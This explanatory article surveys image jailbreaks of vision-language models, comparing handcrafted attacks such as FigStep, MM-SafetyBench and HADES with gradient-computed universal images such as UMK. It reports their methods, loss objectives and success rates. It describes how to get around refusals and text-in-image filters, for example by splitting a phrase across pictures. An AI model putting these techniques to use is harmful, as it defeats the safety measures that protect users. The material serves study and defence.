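# Handcrafted and gradient-based image jailbreaks of multimodal models: making one image per request or one image for all

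## What are the two kinds of image jailbreak, and what is the trade-off between them?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to ask questions about photographs, charts or scanned documents. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse. According to *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the word comes from smartphones, where it meant getting around restrictions set by the manufacturer, above all Apple.

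An image jailbreak relies partly or wholly on a picture to get a harmful request past a model's safety training, and attackers make such pictures in two ways. In a handcrafted attack, people design a scene, layout or piece of lettering that conveys the request. In a gradient-based attack, a program uses a model's gradients to adjust an image's pixels step by step until the model tends to comply. The trade-off is that a handcrafted image usually works on many models but only for the request it depicts, while a gradient-based image can work for many requests but often only on the model it was computed for.

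### How a VLM takes in an image

Multimodal models usually have three parts, which Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) describe in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its content. A connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image together with the user's text and writes the answer. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, follows this design. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its connector merges each two-by-two block of image features into one "visual token", which the language model handles much as it handles a word. The developers first trained only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens, and then trained all three parts together.

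Many open VLMs start from a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful text, and their developers add vision without any further safety training on images. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how well the earlier training carries over to images. They collected 20,531 images of subjects such as guns, knives, bloodshed and pornography and had a model caption each one. Then they gave three small open VLMs either the image or its caption, with an instruction to describe the harmful content. Qwen-VL-Chat withheld a harmful answer for 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun images. The language model inside it, tested alone on the captions, scored 86.4%, so adding vision had left the refusal of text intact but had not extended it to images. The collection also includes pictures of alcohol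 and cigarettes, which few people would mind a model describing, so the gap between the caption and image rates is more informative than either rate alone.

To find the cause, Xu and colleagues located the layers of the network where words like "sorry" gain probability fastest. Masking the harmful words at those layers weakened refusal more than masking them at other layers. At the same layers, the internal representation of a picture had diverged from that of a caption with the same meaning. They argue that the layers that trigger a refusal therefore don't detect that the picture is harmful.

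A similar gap appears in much stronger models. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compares two matching ciphers for harmful requests, one using pictured symbols with a pictured key and the other using nonsense words with a typed key. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of the requests in the visual version and 10.7% in the textual one.

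Even a blank image can make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request. In *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a comparison of attacks and defences on six open VLMs, Weng, Xu and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests as plain text and then again with a blank image attached. The average success rate rose from 29% to 45% according to one automatic judge and from 23% to 40% according to another. It rose to about 74% on the larger MiniGPT4 model according to both judges, but fell slightly on Qwen-VL. Researchers call this loss of refusals safety degradation. One hypothesis is that it results from the distance between a model's representations of images and of text, though *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) describes the link as poorly understood.

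All of this concerns vision added to a finished language model. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) distinguishes this approach from "native" designs, which learn images and language within one shared system. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a shift towards training on images from the start, citing Google's Gemini as one example. Native training might narrow the gap but has not closed it, since Azulay and colleagues' visual attacks also worked on the six frontier models they tried, including two Gemini models.

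### What an experiment measures

The victim model is the model under attack. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard terms for how much access an attacker has to it. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its weights (the numbers set in training) and its gradients (which show how a small change in the input would change the output). Black-box access means the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers. Grey-box access lies in between. Commercial models are usually black boxes, so an attacker who needs gradients computes the image on an open model, called the surrogate, and then tries it on the victim.

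The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. A judge, now usually another language model, decides which answers count. Papers count successes differently. Azulay and colleagues gave each request five attempts, counted a success if any attempt worked, and reported 40.9% for the visual cipher. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead averaged five separate runs and reported 41.9% for its gradient-based attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The two figures are not directly comparable. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 40.9% within five attempts would mean only about 10% per attempt.

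An ASR also needs a no-attack baseline, the success rate when someone simply asks, which is often far from zero. *StructBreak* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put 100 harmful requests directly to six models, including GPT-5, and got harmful answers to between 19% and 33% of them. The choice of requests affects the baseline as much as the choice of model does. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2-VL-7B answered 18% of the plain requests in the SafeBench collection but 0.4% of those in AdvBench. LLaVA-1.6 answered 80% of the SafeBench requests with no attack, so a jailbreak could raise its rate by at most 20 percentage points.

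### The two families and their names

Handcrafted attacks rely on what the picture means. FigStep, the standard example, prints the request as text inside an image. Other attacks split the meaning between a scene and an innocent-looking question, so that neither seems harmful alone. People design the attacks by hand, but software usually draws the pictures, and some attacks have a language model write the details. Handcrafted attacks don't need gradients, so black-box access is enough. Cui and colleagues call them "manually designed". In *Visual-RolePlay* (2024), Ma, Luo and colleagues call them "structure-based", and Weng and colleagues call them "generation-based" because the attacker generates a new image. "Typographic" is a narrower label for attacks that print words.

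Gradient-based attacks change the image's pixels. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount, which isn't possible with discrete words, and the gradient shows which changes make a harmful answer more probable. After many such steps, the image may still look like an ordinary photograph with faint noise, or it may be an abstract pattern. Ma and colleagues call these attacks "perturbation-based", while Weng and colleagues call them "optimisation-based". Zhang and colleagues divide them by whether the attacker works on the victim model directly or through a surrogate.

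Some attacks are hard to classify. Weng and colleagues list the attack *Jailbreak in Pieces* as generation-based in their introduction and as optimisation-based in their catalogue. It uses optimisation to give a harmless-looking image the internal representation of a harmful one, so there is a case for either label.

### A grid of requests and models

An attacker who wants three models to answer each of three harmful requests, A, B and C, must succeed on nine combinations of request and model. The table shows, in idealised form, where a handcrafted image made for request A would succeed and where a gradient-based image computed on Model 1 would succeed.

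| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Request A** | handcrafted and gradient-based | handcrafted | handcrafted |
| **Request B** | gradient-based | neither | neither |
| **Request C** | gradient-based | neither | neither |

An image jailbreak is universal if the same image gets every request answered (success down a column) and transferable if it works on every model (success along a row). The handcrafted image contains the content of request A, so it works on every model for that request but is useless for B and C. The gradient-based image contains no particular request, because the attacker types that separately. The same image therefore works for all three requests, but only on the model whose gradients were used to make it.

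Either method needs three images to cover three requests on three models. The handcrafting attacker must make another image for a fourth request, while the gradient-based attacker can reuse the existing ones. Adding a fourth model requires no new handcrafted images, but the gradient-based attacker needs a new image and cannot compute it directly if the model is closed.

Cui and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on six open models, using 315 requests from SafeBench. FigStep, which makes a separate image for each request, succeeded on 45% to 88% of requests, depending on the model. It did better than asking with no attack on every model except LLaVA-1.6, which was already very compliant. These averages do not show how many individual images worked on all six models, so they are only indirect evidence that a single image can do so. UMK, a gradient-based attack that computes one image together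 with a piece of text, succeeded on 98% of requests on Qwen2-VL-7B, the surrogate model used to compute them. On the other five models it succeeded on between 0.6% and 51%. Even the 51% is weak evidence of transfer, since that model answered 46% of the requests with no attack. On three of the five, UMK did worse than no attack.

According to Cui and colleagues, manually designed attacks need a specific image for each request, while gradient-based attacks can pursue many requests but overfit to the surrogate model, exploiting quirks that other models do not share. Ma and colleagues had already objected in 2024 that existing structure-based attacks "necessitate computation for each query", which they considered impractical for large sets of requests. This objection seems to apply more to attacks that generate a new scene each time than to those that only print a line of text.

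The trade-off is not absolute, because one image can work for many requests and on more than one model. Zhang and colleagues computed one image on Qwen3-VL-8B and tested it on 40 requests they had not used to make it. The image jailbroke Qwen3-VL-8B on 34 of the requests and InternVL3.5-8B, an open model from a different family, on 22.

### Three things called "universal"

Cui et al. and Zhang et al. call an image "universal" if the attacker makes it once and reuses it unchanged with different typed requests.

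Ma and colleagues use "universal" to mean a fixed template. Their attack shows the model a villainous character and asks it to play that role. In the universal version, a language model generates many characters, the researchers score them on sample requests, and the one that does best on a separate validation set becomes the standard. Its portrait and description stay the same, but the harmful question is still printed at the bottom of the picture, so every request produces a different image. Ma and colleagues also describe printing requests directly onto images as a universal attack. FigStep nearly fits that description, but Cui and colleagues left it out of most of their tests because it cannot supply a single universal image.

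In its loosest sense, "universal" describes a fixed procedure, which fits Ma and colleagues' broader phrase, a universal "attack strategy". Luo and colleagues' system, StructBreak, is one such procedure. It rewords a request, has a language model break it into a diagram of linked parts, draws the diagram, tries it on a model and revises it if it fails. These steps can be repeated for any request, but the picture can change completely from one request to the next.

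Only a fixed image fills a column of the grid by itself. A template or procedure needs three different images to fill the same column, so the attacker's effort depends on how much work each new image takes.

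## How do handcrafted attacks work, and what must be remade for each request?

Making a new FigStep image takes very little work, since the attacker only rewords one sentence and prints it as a few lines of text. Gong, Ran and colleagues designed the attack, described in *FigStep* (2023), for black-box access and a single message to the model. The paper appeared in 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference, and many later studies of image jailbreaks use the attack for comparison.

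### FigStep presents the request as an unfinished list

A language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) first rewords the harmful question as the title of a list. A script then prints the title in an image, with the list items left blank. The attacker sends the image with a short typed message asking the target model to fill in the blanks. The message is harmless on its own because only the image names the topic.

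Gong and colleagues expected this to work for two reasons. A model that has learned to refuse typed requests may not refuse one shown as an image. The completion task may also help, because it gives the model a half-finished document to continue rather than a question to answer or refuse.

FigStep uses a template in which the layout and the typed message stay the same for every request, and only the title changes. Rewording 50 requests took 52 seconds and drawing the images took 1.2 seconds, or about one second per request in total.

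The reused parts don't depend on exact wording. Gong and colleagues tried three other versions of the typed message on three models, and the attack succeeded 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 64% to 72% for the original. Changing the lettering mattered more, as writing the words by hand instead of printing them reduced success from 72% to 64% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 72% to 22% on MiniGPT4. They attribute this gap to differences in how well the models recognise images.

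### Results on 500 questions

Gong and colleagues tested the attack on SafeBench, a set of 500 questions they had GPT-4 write, with 50 on each of ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict. Cui and colleagues later drew on the same set. Across six open VLMs, FigStep got harmful answers to 82.5% of the questions on average, compared with 44.8% with no attack. People judged the answers, and a question counted as a success if any of five attempts worked. On a subset of 50 questions, a single attempt succeeded on 82% with LLaVA-1.5 but only about 60% with MiniGPT4 and CogVLM.

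These results are for models from 2023, and the averages combine quite different cases. One version of MiniGPT4 already answered 83.4% of the questions when asked directly, so FigStep added only 1.8 percentage points. CogVLM showed the largest gain, from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its low starting rate had little to do with safety. The model handled text-only messages badly and often replied that the image did not contain the information. Without CogVLM, the average gain falls from 38 points to 29.

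The clearest case is the MiniGPT4 version built on Llama 2, a language model that Meta had trained more strictly to refuse. The attack's success rate on it rose from 23.8% to 82.6%. Even for this model, the results depended heavily on the topic. On seven topics, including fraud, malware and hate speech, the rate rose from 5.1% to 76.9%. On legal, financial and health advice it rose from 67.3% to 96.0%, but many people would not consider a general answer about drafting a contract harmful. An automatic judge that Gong and colleagues tried did not count one such answer. On the 50-question subset, FigStep's success rate was 64% to 72% according to that judge, compared with 82% to 92% according to the human reviewers.

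FigStep was weaker against OpenAI's commercial models, raising the rate from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o. Gong and colleagues attribute this to a filter that looks for harmful text in images. To get around it, they split the harmful phrase among several pictures, each meaningless alone, and reached 70% on GPT-4V and 62% on GPT-4o. This variant needs several new images for each request instead of one.

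### Printing the question is not enough

To test whether the picture alone explains these results, Gong and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes parts of a design to see which ones matter. They gave three models the same 50 questions in six forms. The table shows the percentage of questions that got a harmful answer.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
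|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Typed list, left unfinished | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Typed list, with a request to complete it | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Picture of the list, with no typed text | 4 | 34 | 0 |
| Picture of the question, with a request to answer it | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| Picture of the list, with a request to complete it (FigStep) | 92 | 90 | 82 |

Printing the question in an image worked worse than typing it on LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM. On MiniGPT4, printing the question raised the success rate by only 8 points over typing it, and the typed completion task raised it by 12, but combining the two raised it by 72, so the scenario matters as well as the change of medium. Text alone worked better on LLaVA-1.5, where the completion task reached 60% without an image.

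With 50 questions, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. CogVLM probably scored zero on typed input because it has trouble with text-only messages, not because it refused. FigStep also differs from the printed question in more than the completion task. It uses a title instead of a question, and its typed message asks for answers of a certain length. The experiment therefore supports the design as a whole but doesn't show that the completion task is the cause.

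Printing harmful text has also done poorly on newer models. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) sent each of 1,000 harmful prompts both as typed text and as a picture of the same text, with a neutral instruction to follow it. GPT-4o complied with 35.6% of the typed prompts and at most 7.7% of the printed ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 46.6% and 21.6%. The small open model Qwen3-VL-4B had nearly the same rate for both, at 48.9% and 48.2%, and Mistral Large 3 went from 85.0% to 75.5%.

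Printing thus helped on none of the four models. However, the prompts already contained jailbreak tricks that other researchers had developed for typed text, so this was not quite a test of plain requests. Some of those tricks rely on odd strings of characters computed with a language model's gradients, and their success rate on GPT-4o fell from 76.4% to 4.9% when they were printed as images.

### What the models' internal representations explain

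Gong and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' embeddings, the vectors that represent an input inside the network. They had GPT-4 write 50 harmless questions on each of three topics to compare with the harmful ones. They put all the questions into three formats: the plain typed question, the typed completion task and FigStep. Then they took the vector for each whole input from the model's last layer and used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to see which inputs lay near each other.

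On LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT4, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups in both typed formats but overlapped in the FigStep format. Gong and colleagues conclude that training on images had taught the models what a picture means without teaching them which meanings are unsafe. The list format alone cannot explain the overlap, because the groups stayed separate in the typed completion task, which uses the same words and framing as FigStep. The similar appearance of the pictures might still explain part of it.

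CogVLM does not fit this account. Its harmful and harmless questions overlapped in every format, including plain text. Gong and colleagues suggest that the closer coupling between its visual and language parts causes this overlap, but they did not test this. Since the overlap was there with or without the attack, it cannot explain why FigStep succeeded on CogVLM.

A flat map also discards most of the information in the vectors, so groups that overlap on it may still be separable in the full space. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) supports this possibility. It describes a defence, which its developers tested on FigStep and other collections, that projects the model's representation at one layer onto that at another. After the projection, harmful and harmless inputs that had been interwoven were separated clearly enough for a simple linear classifier to sort them. This suggests that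 a VLM can contain information about an input's harmfulness without using it to refuse.

Balakrishnan and colleagues measured how close the embedding of a printed prompt lies to the embedding of the same words as text, using two separate embedding models and varying the size of the lettering. The attack worked more often when the two embeddings were closer, with correlations between distance and success of −0.71 to −0.93. Legibility probably explains this. With the smallest lettering, GPT-4o complied with 0.3% of the prompts, and success on all four models rose quickly once the words were large enough to read, then levelled off.

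This can be true even if pictures succeed because the model represents them differently from text. A picture may have to resemble the text closely enough for the model to understand the request, but not in whatever respect triggers a refusal. Xu and colleagues' work on the layers where refusals begin is consistent with this explanation.

Other handcrafted images may work through different parts of the network. In *Reading Scene States*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared FigStep with several other kinds of input, including photographs of scenes that imply a harmful activity. They measured how strongly each layer's state pointed towards words of refusal and risk, then switched off selected components to see how that signal changed. In InternVL3.5, six of nine interventions had significantly different effects on FigStep and on the scenes. An explanation of how printed lists work may therefore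 not apply to photographs of scenes.

### MM-SafetyBench replaces the harmful phrase with a picture

FigStep moves the whole request into the image. An alternative is to leave most of the question in the text and replace only its harmful phrase with a picture. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report in *MM-SafetyBench* that LLaVA-1.5 rarely answered harmful questions paired with an unrelated photograph. It answered about 5% of those about illegal activities, and considerably more when the picture showed the subject of the question. They hypothesize that a relevant picture engages the part of the model that was trained on images but not on safety examples, while an irrelevant one leaves the language model in control, but they did not look inside the model to check.

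They turned the observation into a collection of 1,680 questions in 13 categories. For each question, GPT-4 picked out the key phrase, and software produced three images: a picture of the subject from the image generator Stable Diffusion, the phrase in plain lettering, and the two stacked together. They also reworded the question so that it refers to the image instead of naming the subject. Each request needs a new key phrase, a new image and new text, whereas FigStep's typed message never changes. The procedure and the pattern for rewording stay the same across requests.

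The lettering accounted for nearly all of the increase in the attack's success rate. On the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the average success rate was 41.0% for typed questions, 45.4% with the generated picture, 71.5% with the lettering and 72.1% with both. The larger version gave almost the same figures. A printed phrase names the question's subject exactly, whereas a generated picture can show several things and leave it unclear which one the question means.

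The averages also understate the effect on plainly harmful requests, because the smaller model already answered 79% to 95% of the typed questions in five categories (politics, law, finance, health and government decisions). On illegal activity, it answered 5.3% of requests with text, 22.7% with the generated picture and 79.4% with the lettering.

A model can have a low attack success rate on this test without being safe. Liu and colleagues tested twelve VLMs and found that some failed to read the lettering, while others described the picture instead of answering the question. IDEFICS, an open model, scored well largely because its answers were unrelated to the request. The researchers therefore also counted explicit refusals, and found no model with both a low attack success rate and a high refusal rate.

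### HADES adds a more harmful scene

*Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes HADES, an attack that builds on the same idea and adds a gradient-based part. Its image has up to three layers. The first shows the harmful keyword as text, and the typed question refers to it. The second is a generated scene related to the request. One model captions the scene, another scores how harmful the caption is, and a language model revises the image generator's prompt over several rounds to make the scene more harmful. The third is an abstract image, computed with the victim model's gradients to make that model begin its answer by agreeing.

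The attacker can reuse some of these layers but must make a new scene and reword the question for each request. The lettering can be reused for requests that share a keyword, and in Li and colleagues' collection of 750 requests, three share each keyword. One computed image covers a whole category of harm, such as violence or financial crime, but computing it requires access to the model's weights. Li and colleagues could therefore use only the lettering and the scene against the closed models GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision.

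On Gemini Pro Vision, showing the keyword as lettering in an image, alongside the original typed question, succeeded on 34.4% of requests. Success rose to 51.3% when the keyword was removed from the text and appeared only in the image, and to 71.6% when the scene was added. GPT-4V resisted much better, with a final success rate of 15.1%. On LLaVA-1.5, removing the keyword from the text lowered success from 65.6% to 58.1%. Li and colleagues explain that the model read the lettering poorly and so mistook some requests for harmless ones. Adding the scene raised success to 78.5%, and adding the computed image raised it to 90.3%. The researchers prompted the open models up to five times until they spelled out the keyword, so even these figures assume some success at reading.

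Adding the scene in HADES raised the success rate by about 20 points on both LLaVA-1.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, while adding a generated picture to the lettering in MM-SafetyBench raised it by less than one point. HADES revises its scenes to make them more harmful, and its success rate rose with the number of revision rounds, so the extra work per image probably explains some of the difference. The two papers also used different requests and judges, which could explain part of the gap.

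Li and colleagues' attack has not become more effective against newer commercial models, although they predicted that it would as models got better at reading images. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested all three designs under a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was harmful, matched the request and gave enough detail. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded.

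| Attack | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| MM-SafetyBench images | 5.1 | 2.9 | 24.2 |

HADES reached a 24.5% success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Open models remained more vulnerable: FigStep succeeded on 28% to 51% of requests across five of them. Models that read text in images well are less likely to misread a harmful request, which removes one reason for an attack to fail, but being able to read the request also lets them learn to refuse it.

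### From one picture to a set of video frames

In *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues extended FigStep's layout to video. They first repeated a single FigStep image as the frames of a short clip. This raised the success rate on all five models they tried, but by less than six percentage points on each.

Their full attack, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, varies the frames. A language model rewords the harmful request in many ways and also writes harmless questions on the same subject. Software prints all of them in the unfinished-list layout, compares the pictures using CLIP, an open model that turns images into embeddings, and keeps a few harmful frames that lie especially close to harmless ones. The typed message is the same for every request, as in FigStep, but each new request takes dozens of candidate pictures instead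 of one. Software does all of this, so the extra work requires computing rather than human effort.

The average success rate was 36.4% for the video and 25.9% for the still FigStep image. The gain ranged from less than two percentage points on VideoLLaMA2 to almost sixteen on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where success rose from 14.4% to 30.0%. The effect also depended on the topic of the request. On Qwen2-VL, the video raised success on malware requests from 63.2% to 91.2% but lowered it on health advice from 33.0% to 7.8%.

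The same study gives firmer support for part of Gong and colleagues' explanation. Wang and colleagues paired 160 harmful requests with harmless ones, printed both in FigStep's format and compared their full vectors rather than a two-dimensional map. The closer a harmful input was to its harmless partner, the less likely Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL were to begin with a refusal, with moderate to strong correlations of 0.56 to 0.85 in absolute value. These correlations do not prove that similarity causes compliance, but choosing frames for similarity was associated with a higher success rate.

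### Why these images need no surrogate model

Apart from HADES's computed layer, these attacks need no gradients because they use abilities that developers deliberately give VLMs: reading text, recognising objects and connecting a picture with a question. FigStep's design worked on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT4 and CogVLM even though these models use different vision encoders and connectors. Wang and colleagues use an open model to choose their frames, but only to compare finished pictures, and they don't adjust pixels to suit a particular VLM.

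This makes it easy to try the same image on another model, though success depends on that model's safety training and filters. Wu and colleagues show that the approach still works on recent systems when the picture conveys the request less directly. The attacker draws an activity in progress and asks the model to interpret or continue it, but doesn't state the harmful aim. A request with several stages needs a separate scene and question for each stage, and the attacker then combines the answers. The attack succeeded on an average of 71.2% of requests across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

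Wu and colleagues also tested how much the exact pixels matter. They redrew each of 75 photographs of scenes as pixel art, a pencil sketch, an oil painting and a film noir still, keeping the question the same. The average success rate was 61.5% for the originals and between 57.0% and 61.7% for the redrawn versions. The attack still worked because redrawing preserved the content of the scene. Redrawing would probably disable a gradient-based image, whose effect depends on precise pixel values.

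## How can one computed image work for many requests?

An attacker can make one image work for many requests by computing it on many requests at once. The attacker collects pairs of a harmful request and the start of the answer they want. A program then searches for a single image that makes all those answers likely. The image may also work for requests outside that collection.

### The summed objective

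Let x be the image, q₁ to qₙ the requests and a₁ to aₙ the wanted answers. The standard objective is to find the image with the smallest total loss:

L(x) = Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | qᵢ, x)

Here p(aᵢ | qᵢ, x) is the probability that the model gives answer aᵢ when it receives request qᵢ with image x. A VLM writes one token at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the ones before it. The loss for a pair is zero if the model is certain to give aᵢ, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

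The target answer is usually just an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request. The attacker doesn't need to write the harmful content, because a model that starts by agreeing will often go on to comply.

At each step, the program computes the loss on some of the pairs, uses the gradient to find how each pixel affects that loss, and shifts all the pixels slightly to reduce it. If a pixel leaves its allowed range, the usual method, projected gradient descent, moves it back inside. The range can cover all possible colours or only a narrow band that keeps the image close to an ordinary photograph.

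Suppose an attacker has two requests and must choose between two images.

| | Probability of answer 1 | Probability of answer 2 | Summed loss | Chance of getting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image A** | 0.9 | 0.01 | 4.71 | 0.9% |
| **Image B** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.83 | 16% |

Image A would produce slightly more wanted answers on average (0.91 out of two, compared with 0.80), but the program would choose image B because its loss is lower. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so minimising the loss maximises the chance of getting every wanted answer. A single very low probability makes that chance tiny. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the loss by 0.69, while raising one from 0.90 to 0.91 reduces it by only 0.01. The program therefore reduces the loss most by improving the image on the requests where it is least likely to work.

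In this example, making the image work for more requests lowers the probability of the first answer from 0.9 to 0.4. An image that gave both answers a probability of 0.9 would avoid this trade-off, but only experiments can show whether such images exist.

### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

An attacker can use the same objective to compute a string of text to add to each request. But words are discrete, so the gradient only indicates which replacements might help. GCG, the standard gradient-based attack on text, therefore tries many replacements at each step and keeps the best. For an image, one gradient calculation gives a useful direction for changing every pixel.

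Images can also vary in far more ways than text. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares an image that MiniGPT4 converts into 32 tokens with a text of 32 words. The image can take about 10^362,507 forms, and the text about 10^128 if the vocabulary has 10,000 words. The larger space gives a program that can follow a gradient more ways to reduce the loss, although it would make a blind search harder.

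Qi and colleagues then minimised the same loss twice, once by changing an image and once by changing text. The text search needed about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss, even when they allowed only small changes to the image. They caution that no theory guarantees the image's advantage and that better methods for text may narrow it.

An image also succeeded more often than a text string when Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, trained both on the same 66 pairs of requests and answers for MiniGPT4. On 100 requests not used in training, the image succeeded on 83% and the text on 50%.

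### Qi and colleagues train an image on harmful text alone

Qi and colleagues' own attack uses a simpler objective without requests. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity as a whole, and computed an image that, without any accompanying text, made the model likely to write them. The idea came from prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by optimising its input instead of its weights. The researchers hoped that using the sentences as examples of a harmful style would produce an image that made the model more likely to write harmful content in general.

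On MiniGPT4, one computed image worked for many requests. Qi and colleagues paired the image with 40 harmful instructions, generated ten answers to each and judged the answers by hand. Compared with an ordinary image, the computed one raised the success rate from 26.2% to 78.5% on attacks on identity groups and from 20.0% to 63.3% on hostility to humanity. Both subjects are close to those of the training sentences. Success also rose on two subjects the training sentences did not cover, from 48.9% to 91.1% on disinformation and from 50.1% to 84.0% on violence and crime.

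This is good evidence that one image can work for many requests, although the model already complied with about half of the instructions in the last two groups. Qi and colleagues also tested a version of LLaVA built on the more strictly trained Llama 2, using 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations. The share of toxic outputs rose from 9.2% to 52.3%. That result concerns offensive language, which a model can produce without following a harmful instruction.

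### Niu and colleagues train on requests and answers

Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, summed the objective over pairs of requests and answers. They trained each image on 25 requests from AdvBench and tested it on 100 others. The success rate on the test requests was 92% on both MiniGPT4 with Llama 2 and MiniGPT-v2, a later model. The rates on the training requests were 88% and 92% respectively, so the images worked at least as well on new requests.

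The 92% probably overstates how often the model gave useful harmful content. The researchers counted answers that mostly repeated or reworded the request as successes, and their main results for these images don't include a baseline without the attack.

Niu and colleagues also tried to compute a faint pattern that would work when added to any photograph in a category, such as bombs or drugs. For each of eight categories, they trained the pattern on 25 requests and ten photographs and tested it on five requests and ten photographs. The success rate ranged from 0% to 38%, depending on the category and model. The pattern had to work across pictures as well as requests and also stay faint, so the experiment does not show which requirement lowered the success rate more.

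### UMK combines an image with text

Wang, Ji and colleagues found that an image trained on Qi and colleagues' harmful sentences could make MiniGPT4 abusive without making it do what the user asked. When asked for a computer virus, it produced a tirade about humans as carriers of a virus. An image trained on answers that agree to requests could lead the model to agree and then write something harmless. When asked for a message encouraging self-harm, it wrote one urging the reader to seek help.

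UMK (Universal Master Key) combines the two kinds of training. The researchers first computed an image on the derogatory sentences. They then trained it further on 66 pairs of requests and answers while also computing a near-gibberish string that the attacker adds after each request. The table shows results on 100 held-out AdvBench requests. Human judges counted an answer only if it was harmful, relevant and useful.

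| Input to MiniGPT4 | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 37 |
| Text trained on pairs | 50 |
| Image trained on harmful sentences | 64 |
| Image trained on pairs | 83 |
| Image trained on sentences, then pairs | 89 |
| Image and text trained on pairs | 92 |
| Image trained on sentences, then image and text trained on pairs (UMK) | 96 |

Most of the gain is possible with an image alone, since the best image without added text reached 89% success. Adding text raised success by seven to nine points, and starting with the harmful sentences raised it by four to six.

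The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists UMK among the "query-agnostic" attacks, meaning they don't depend on a particular request. UMK's image is reused together with a text string, so the attacker must add the same string every time.

The held-out requests came from the same collection as the training requests, so they were a fairly easy test. On Qi and colleagues' 40 instructions, UMK succeeded 98.7% of the time for violence and crime, the category closest to AdvBench, but only 46.7% for hostility to humanity. In that category, the image trained on harmful sentences succeeded 60.0% of the time and the image trained only on pairs 6.7%, compared with 33.3% with no attack. Wang, Ji and colleagues attribute UMK's weaker result to wording, because most instructions in that category are questions and the training requests were commands. Each category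 contains few instructions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but an image that works for unseen requests can still depend on their wording.

The researchers also replaced the added text with a second computed image, which gave them more tokens to optimise. The success rate fell in all four categories, and on disinformation it dropped from 95.6% to 68.9%. The model tended to agree twice, or to agree and then stop. The researchers suggest that two images trained to produce agreement overshadowed the typed request.

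### Training image and text in turn

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, also computed an image and a string of text, alternating between adjusting the image with the text held fixed and adjusting the text with the image held fixed. This let them use a string half as long as GCG's in their comparison. They also averaged information from slightly altered versions of the image and text to make the attack less dependent on the details of one model.

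They trained on 25 AdvBench requests and tested on three random sets of 100 others, with GPT-4 judging whether each answer fulfilled the request. The attack succeeded on 80% of held-out requests on LLaVA-7B and 85% on MiniGPT-v2. Qi and colleagues' method reached 46% and 66% on the same models, and GCG, which uses only text, reached 75% and 77%. Images therefore don't always work better than text, and success also depends on what output the attacker trains the image to produce.

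On LLaVA-7B, the attack's success still depended mostly on the image. The success rate fell from 80% to 70% when the researchers left the text out of the training, but to 10% when they left out the image instead.

They also counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, Qi and colleagues' method succeeded on 90% of requests on MiniGPT-v2, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was used to grade the answers. Many answers without a refusal did not provide what the attacker requested.

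### Fusion models make the gradient harder to use

The models discussed so far represent images as continuous vectors, so a program can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. Meta's open Chameleon models are fusion models, which convert pictures and words into tokens from a shared vocabulary. To convert a picture, they replace each of its vectors with the nearest entry in a fixed list. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the entry the same, so an attacker can't use the gradient to decide how to change the pixels.

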